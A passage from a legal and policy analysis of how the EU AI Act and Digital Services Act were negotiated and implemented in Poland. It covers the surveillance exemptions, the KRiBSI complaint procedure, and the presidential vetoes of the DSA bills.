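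Article 5 does not ban searches of recorded footage. Article 26 requires the police to request approval within 48 hours when they use such a search to look for a suspect or a convicted person. They do not need approval to first identify a possible suspect if they rely on objective facts linked to the crime. So an officer with footage of a robbery could run the robber's face through a database without asking a judge. The Act treats a search after a short delay as live, to stop the police from evading the ban, but does not specify how long that delay can be.

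The campaigners did better on some related practices. They had asked for bans on emotion recognition and on predicting crime. Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. It also bans the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. But police and border authorities can still use emotion recognition, and the coalition did not get the ban it wanted on profiling in immigration enforcement.

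### National security and the closed register

The 2021 proposal exempted military AI. The Council added an exemption for national security, and Article 2(3) of the final Act exempts systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of body uses them.

Governments relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". On this view, the EU had no power to tell intelligence agencies which AI systems they could use.

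Konopczyński feared that the exemption would let officials decide for themselves when the Act applied, because anyone they called a threat to national security would lose the Act's protection. He thought the danger was greatest in countries where the rule of law was already weak.

The EU's highest court had given critics some support in 2020. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about the retention of communications data, it held that governments do not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But the case concerned duties that states had imposed on telecoms companies, and the court distinguished these from surveillance that a state carries out entirely by itself. The treaty argument is therefore fairly strong for a system that an intelligence agency builds and runs, and weaker when a private company does the work, but Article 2(3) exempts both.

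Because of the word "exclusively", the Act applies when the police use the same system to investigate ordinary thefts. Such use is hard to discover, because people rarely know that a security agency is watching them. Głowacka and Youngs had described a similar problem with Pegasus, phone spyware that its maker sold to governments. Głowacka and colleagues cited research that had traced it to 45 countries, including Poland, and reported its misuse against journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians in at least four. They noted that it left few traces, which made it hard to hold anyone to account.

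Polish agencies must still respect the European Convention on Human Rights, under which Panoptykon's activists won the surveillance case in May 2024. But the European Court of Human Rights usually reviews a system years after the state starts using it.

Secrecy also affects systems that the Act covers. The Commission had proposed a public database in which only providers would register high-risk systems. The coalition wanted every deployer to register as well, and to state where and why it used a system and what its impact assessment had found. Under Article 49, public authorities must register their use, but most private deployers need not. Police, migration and border systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

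Police have a reasonable case for hiding operational details from criminals, but hiding the fact that they use a particular type of system is much harder to justify. A lawyer looking for a test case would need to know at least which types of system a force uses.

### Who decides what is high-risk

In the Commission's proposal, a system was high-risk if its purpose appeared on the Act's list. Companies objected that this would cover trivial software. A program that finds duplicate job applications, for example, would fall under recruitment and be subject to the same requirements as one that ranks candidates.

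Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm and does something limited, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. More than 100 organisations opposed this exemption in the last stage of the negotiations, according to Moje Państwo Foundation's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*. They blamed the loophole on lobbying by large technology companies and said it would undermine the whole law. Konopczyński had also criticised the vague test of "significance" and warned that companies would end up policing themselves.

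An article in Verfassungsblog (2024) argued that "preparatory" software can still shape a decision, because people tend to trust a computer's suggestions. It added that the authorities might lack the resources to check companies' claims, and proposed that providers should at least have to apply for an exemption.

The final text does not require that, but it limits the damage. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so neither a program that ranks job candidates nor Ewa's credit score can be exempted. A provider that exempts its system must document its reasons and register the system, and an authority can overrule the provider. "Undermining the entire legislation" was therefore too strong, although much depends on whether the authorities check these exemptions.

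Parliament also tried to add the largest platforms' recommender systems, which are Głowacka's field, to the high-risk list, but the negotiators dropped the idea.

The campaigners had more success with the fundamental rights impact assessment. The proposal put nearly all the duties on providers, who cannot know how every customer will use a system. The coalition wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to assess the system's effects on people before using it. Konopczyński reported that companies lobbied to weaken this duty, and more than 150 European business representatives signed an open letter against what they saw as restrictive rules.

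Article 27 requires the assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Ewa's bank would have to describe how it uses the score, who the score might harm and how, how employees supervise the system, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how it handles complaints. It would have to send the results to the authority, but not publish them or consult borrowers. An ordinary employer that uses AI for recruitment does not have to do an assessment.

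### What the campaigners gained and lost

Konopczyński credited the EDRi network's campaigns with getting the impact assessment and the main procedural rights into Parliament's text. He was a campaigner himself, but the wording of Article 27 partly supports his claim. EDRi, Panoptykon and seven other organisations had proposed that deployers define the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected", and the Act uses almost the same phrase. The campaigners had less influence once the governments joined the negotiations, especially over policing and security. AlgorithmWatch, which had helped to draft the coalition's demands, called the Act "a humble step forward" for fundamental rights in *A guide to the AI Act, the EU's new AI rulebook* (2022, updated 2025).

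| Article | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2(3): national security | The Act still covers systems that also serve ordinary policing | Any control over systems used only for national security |
| 5: banned uses | Limits on live facial recognition, and partial bans on emotion recognition and crime prediction | A full ban on biometric identification, live or recorded, by anyone |
| 6(3): way out of high-risk status | No exemption for profiling, and a duty to register exempted systems | Removal of the provider's power to exempt its own system |
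| 27: impact assessment | A duty for public bodies, lenders and some insurers | A duty for every deployer, with published results |
| 85: complaints | A complaint open to anyone, including organisations | A right to a decision, and to go to court if the authority does nothing |
| 86: explanations | An explanation even when a human makes the final decision | A right to contest the decision, and explanations for systems that are not high-risk |

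## 2024 to 2026: applying the AI Act and the DSA in Poland

The AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority, but Poland first had to set one up. The government published a draft law in October 2024. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed the Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems on 11 June 2026, and President Karol Nawrocki signed it in July. The law took effect on 11 August, but the new supervisor, KRiBSI, could not inspect anyone, open cases or impose fines until 28 October, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Od środy można składać skargi na działanie systemów AI* (2026). The EU's bans on certain uses of AI had applied since February 2025, so Poland had no AI supervisor to enforce them for more than a year and a half.

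Głowacka is not known to have commented on this law. Her recorded comments from these years concern the Polish bills on the DSA.

### How to complain to KRiBSI

The Sejm's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) sets out the procedure. This is the version sent to the Senate, which could still propose amendments. Marek, a hypothetical call-centre worker, believes his employer is breaking the ban on emotion recognition at work by using software that judges his mood from his voice.

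1. Marek sends KRiBSI a complaint, electronically if he can. He has to name or describe the system, set out the facts and explain why he thinks it is illegal. He names the company responsible if he can find out which one it is.
2. KRiBSI considers the complaint, if necessary with other authorities. If it finds that someone may have broken the law, it opens a case. The Act sets no deadline for this stage.
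3. The case can last up to six months. If KRiBSI has good reason to suspect a breach, it can warn the employer and specify what to do, such as switching the function off or informing the staff. The employer has 21 days to report back.
4. If KRiBSI finds a breach, it orders the employer to remove the effects within 14 days and can impose a fine. For a banned practice, the EU maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

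A faster procedure applies to systems that directly threaten life, health, safety or fundamental rights. KRiBSI then has seven days and can order the operator to stop using the system immediately.

Only those accused of a breach are parties to the case, so the employer can appeal to a specialised court in Warsaw within a month, but Marek cannot. The Act's rules on proceedings also do not require KRiBSI to tell him the outcome. He may be able to read the decision in KRiBSI's online bulletin, but there will be no decision if KRiBSI never opens a case.

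The Act explains how to submit a complaint but omits most of what would make a complaint the legal remedy Poland's Ombudsman had wanted. For example, KRiBSI does not have to send Marek a short letter saying what it decided. There are good reasons to limit complainants' access to case files, which may contain trade secrets, but they do not justify omitting this requirement.

Companies get better treatment when they ask KRiBSI for a binding opinion on whether their plans comply with the law. A request costs 150 zloty (about €35), and KRiBSI has 30 days to answer, or 60 in a complicated case. If it misses the deadline, the company's own interpretation counts as the official opinion, and the company cannot suffer for following it until KRiBSI changes or withdraws it.

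KRiBSI can also settle a case. A company that stops the breach and discloses what happened can have its fine cut by 20% to 70%, or by up to 90% if it reported itself. The company may promise to compensate people for the damage, but the Act gives those people no say in the terms. KRiBSI cannot settle if the company's conduct led to a death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment, but it can if the conduct violated fundamental rights, the kind of harm Panoptykon and its allies most wanted the AI Act to address.

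An organisation such as Panoptykon may achieve more by persuading KRiBSI's advisory council to request a case than by filing an ordinary complaint, because the Act requires KRiBSI to open a case when the council requests one. The council has 9 to 15 members. Human rights foundations can nominate candidates, but KRiBSI chooses the members from the nominees.

### Who runs KRiBSI

KRiBSI has seven members. The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and the chair appoints two deputies after an open competition. The regulators for consumer protection, finance, broadcasting and telecommunications each choose one of the other four members. The data protection authority has no seat, although AI systems often process personal data. It cooperates with KRiBSI and chooses one of the five people who shortlist candidates for deputy chair.

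KRiBSI's staff work for the digital ministry, which also promotes AI. The Act makes them independent of the ministry when they act for KRiBSI. Its spending limit for 2027 is 23.74 million zloty, or about €5.5 million.

The chair has the casting vote, authorises inspections and picks the deputies. The Sejm can dismiss the chair only on a few specific grounds. Candidates need expertise in AI and at least three years in management at organisations that work in digital technology, but no experience in human rights.

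On 10 September 2026, Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska, a group that campaigns for open government, published *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI*, an appeal over the choice of KRiBSI's first chair. Watchdog Polska and 21 other organisations asked the speakers of both houses of parliament to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing. They wanted candidates to explain how they would run KRiBSI and to answer questions from civil society.

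Panoptykon probably prepared or sent the letter, since the file name begins with "Panoptykon" and gives the date 9 September. The announcement does not name an author, so the text cannot be attributed to Głowacka.

### The secret services

Article 2 of the Polish act excludes defence, national security matters that involve the secret services, and the statutory tasks of the two military intelligence and counterintelligence services. The prime minister, or the minister who coordinates the secret services, supervises how they use AI.

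The EU exemption depends on a system's purpose, but the Polish exclusion depends more on who uses the system. Suppose the Internal Security Agency (ABW) uses the same program to look for spies and investigate ordinary corruption. The AI Act still applies, because national security is not the program's only purpose, and Poland cannot change that through national law. But KRiBSI would probably be unable to inspect the agency, because the prime minister's supervision covers any AI system that a secret service uses. Polish law therefore leaves the agency without an independent AI supervisor even when the AI Act applies.

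It is reasonable to keep classified systems from a commission whose staff work in a civilian ministry. But the prime minister is politically responsible for the services and may not want to expose their mistakes. The Act requires ABW and the foreign intelligence agency to include a section on AI in their activity reports, but it creates no procedure for people to complain to the prime minister.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

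Even outside the secret services, much of the AI Act is not yet enforceable. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. The EU wanted to give companies more time, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

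Marek can complain now because the ban on emotion recognition at work already applies. Ewa, the loan applicant in the earlier example, is in a weaker position. If she complained that her bank had not assessed how its credit scoring affected people's rights, the bank could answer that it did not yet have to. Her right to an explanation under Article 86 also depends on the system being high-risk, so she probably could not use it before December 2027. Until then, she would do better relying on the GDPR and consumer credit law.

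### Głowacka's comments on the first DSA bill

Poland should have appointed a Digital Services Coordinator by February 2024. In May 2025, the European Commission took Poland and four other countries to the EU's highest court for failing to apply the DSA properly.

That same month, the government gave the role to the head of the telecommunications regulator UKE. The Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, Poland's digital ministry, explained in its replies to a public hearing on the bill that the coordinator could take part in the European board of DSA regulators but could not make decisions that affected citizens or companies.

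Besides appointing a coordinator, the bill would have let the head of UKE order platforms to block illegal content. The ministry's table of comments lists Głowacka as the speaker for Panoptykon. She urged the government not to delay the DSA any longer, but warned that someone could use the blocking procedure to silence critics. She was also worried about arbitrary decisions by an institution with no experience of such cases. But she supported the idea of a public, independent body that could review the platforms' own decisions, a more specific version of the "state control" she had called for in 2016.

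Panoptykon and the Helsinki Foundation asked for several safeguards. Głowacka later described the final bill's contents in an interview with Seavon (2026) for *Poland’s DSA Veto Shows How National Politics Can Stall EU Tech Rules*.

| Request | Ministry's reply | Bill that parliament passed |
|---|---|---|
| Allow blocking only for serious crimes | It was considering a closed list of offences | 27 listed offences |
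| Hear the author of the content | It was considering notifying authors so that they could take part | Authors could take part |
| Allow an appeal to the ordinary courts | It was discussing this with the justice ministry | Courts could review orders, and an appeal suspended the order |
| Guarantee pluralism and expertise at UKE | No specific answer | Politically independent officials and a public register of orders |

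The ministry accepted most of these requests, but IAB Polska, which represents the online advertising industry, also wanted authors to take part and courts to decide. Głowacka had warned that most users might be unable to use the procedure for restoring content that a platform had wrongly removed, and the ministry did not answer this point specifically.

Other speakers wanted faster removal. Julia Kata of Trans-Fuzja, a foundation that supports transgender people, said that platforms took too long to remove hateful posts or left them up, even when the posts threatened particular people. The same conflict between fast removal and safeguards for authors had come up in the 2016 debate.

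### The January veto

Nawrocki vetoed the bill in January 2026. He accepted the aim of protecting users, especially children, but thought the bill gave officials too much power over what people said online. He called this "administrative censorship" and compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*.

Panoptykon had tried to prevent the veto. Earlier that week, it published an appeal by 132 experts to the president's wife, Marta Nawrocka, who had campaigned against online threats (Notes from Poland, *Polish president vetoes Orwellian law allowing blocking of online content*, 2026).

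Głowacka told Seavon that worries about free speech had been "entirely justified" when the government published its early draft in 2025. She thought the new safeguards had greatly reduced the risk by the time of the veto, which in her view "lacked substantive justification and was purely political in nature". WBJ reported that her colleague Katarzyna Szymielewicz also called the veto political and stressed that Poles had no effective way to appeal when platforms arbitrarily removed their content.

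Głowacka was defending a compromise her foundation had helped negotiate, but the safeguards support her case. An official could not have kept a post offline against the author's wishes while a court considered an appeal. An author might still have missed the notice or been unwilling to go to court. That risk was a reason to improve the procedure, but the veto also stopped the parts of the bill unrelated to blocking.

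Those parts also mattered to the government, which had asked the Commission in December 2025 to investigate TikTok over AI-generated content that encouraged Poles to leave the EU. Poland could make that request without a fully empowered coordinator, but according to Seavon, it was the only EU country that had failed to designate one.

### Two bills and a second veto

The government then split the legislation into two bills. One set up the authorities and their ordinary powers, and the other dealt with blocking and restoring content. IAB Polska had suggested a similar split at the earlier hearing, so that disagreement over blocking would not delay the rest of the DSA.

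Panoptykon thought the new compromise was too weak in at least one respect. In June 2026, UODO's *Ochrona dzieci i walka z deepfake’ami wymagają bardziej rygorystycznych przepisów* reported that the foundation and the head of the data protection authority both wanted stricter rules, such as the power to make a removal order take effect immediately.

Panoptykon therefore disagreed with both sides. Unlike the president, it wanted the state to be able to order removals, and it wanted some of those orders to take effect faster than the government proposed. This position is in some tension with the safeguard Głowacka had praised in January, under which an appeal kept the content online. But that safeguard could leave a sexual deepfake online for months while a court considered the case, so immediate removal makes sense for such images, provided a court can review the decision quickly. The UODO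 article attributes this position to the foundation, not to Głowacka.

The Sejm passed the first bill on 31 July 2026. Nawrocki signed it, according to PCh24.pl's *Warzecha* (2026), a column that strongly opposed the government's plans. He vetoed the second bill on 13 November.

The vetoed act would have created a faster procedure for blocking content such as threats, violence and the exploitation of children. It would also have let an authority order a platform to restore content it had wrongly removed. wPolityce.pl's *Kluczowa decyzja prezydenta! Zawetował tę ustawę* (2026) reported that Nawrocki again warned of an official acting as censor. Under the act, the authorities could have added an entire domain to a register of blocked sites. Petryszyn's *Prezydenckie weto i obawy o cenzurę. Nowe zasady blokowania treści wstrzymane* (2026) quotes Nawrocki's objection that a single illegal comment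 could therefore take down a whole news site, and that the threat of this would give officials power over how sites moderated content.

This objection is stronger than the comparison with Orwell, because blocking a domain also cuts off access to everything lawful on the site. That risk depended on when officials could use the register. At the earlier hearing, the ministry had described domain blocking as a fallback for cases where blocking only the illegal content was technically impossible. If the final act kept that condition, a news site that could delete the comment would have been at little risk of being blocked. Głowacka's January criticism concerned the first bill, so it does not establish whether the new rules on domains were proportionate.

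Nawrocki also argued that existing Polish and EU law already gave the state the tools to fight online crime. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital minister, replied that the act would have let the state react faster. He said the veto benefited criminals and large platforms, which would continue to decide what people saw. Prime Minister Donald Tusk also criticised the veto.

Kozak and Giza (2026), in *Ekspertki o decyzji prezydenta*, published in Rzeczpospolita, conceded that the rules were imperfect but thought they would have provided the beginnings of a system for dealing with the most flagrant abuses. They also criticised the president for ignoring the role of platforms. That criticism is also fair from Głowacka's point of view, because the veto stopped officials not only from blocking posts but also from reversing what Panoptykon calls private censorship.

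### What the coordinator can do now

The head of UKE took on the coordinator's full role on 6 November 2026. The Sejm's *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o świadczeniu usług drogą elektroniczną* (2026), the version of the first bill sent to the Senate, divides supervision among three authorities. The consumer authority UOKiK handles online marketplaces and breaches that harm consumers, the head of the broadcasting council KRRiT handles video-sharing platforms, and UKE handles everything else.

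UKE can certify Polish out-of-court dispute bodies and appoint trusted flaggers, and the act provides for vetted researchers' access to platforms' data. It also sets out procedures for investigating and fining companies that break the DSA. An advisory council includes people nominated by the Ombudsman, the data protection authority and other institutions, and civil society groups can propose candidates.

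UKE did not get the power, which the vetoed act included, to order a platform to remove or restore a particular post. So if Facebook removed SIN's page today, a complaint to UKE would not bring it back, and SIN might still have to sue. But the July act includes rules on civil liability for breaches of the DSA, so SIN could base a new lawsuit directly on Facebook's duties to give reasons and allow an appeal, instead of on personal rights as in 2019.
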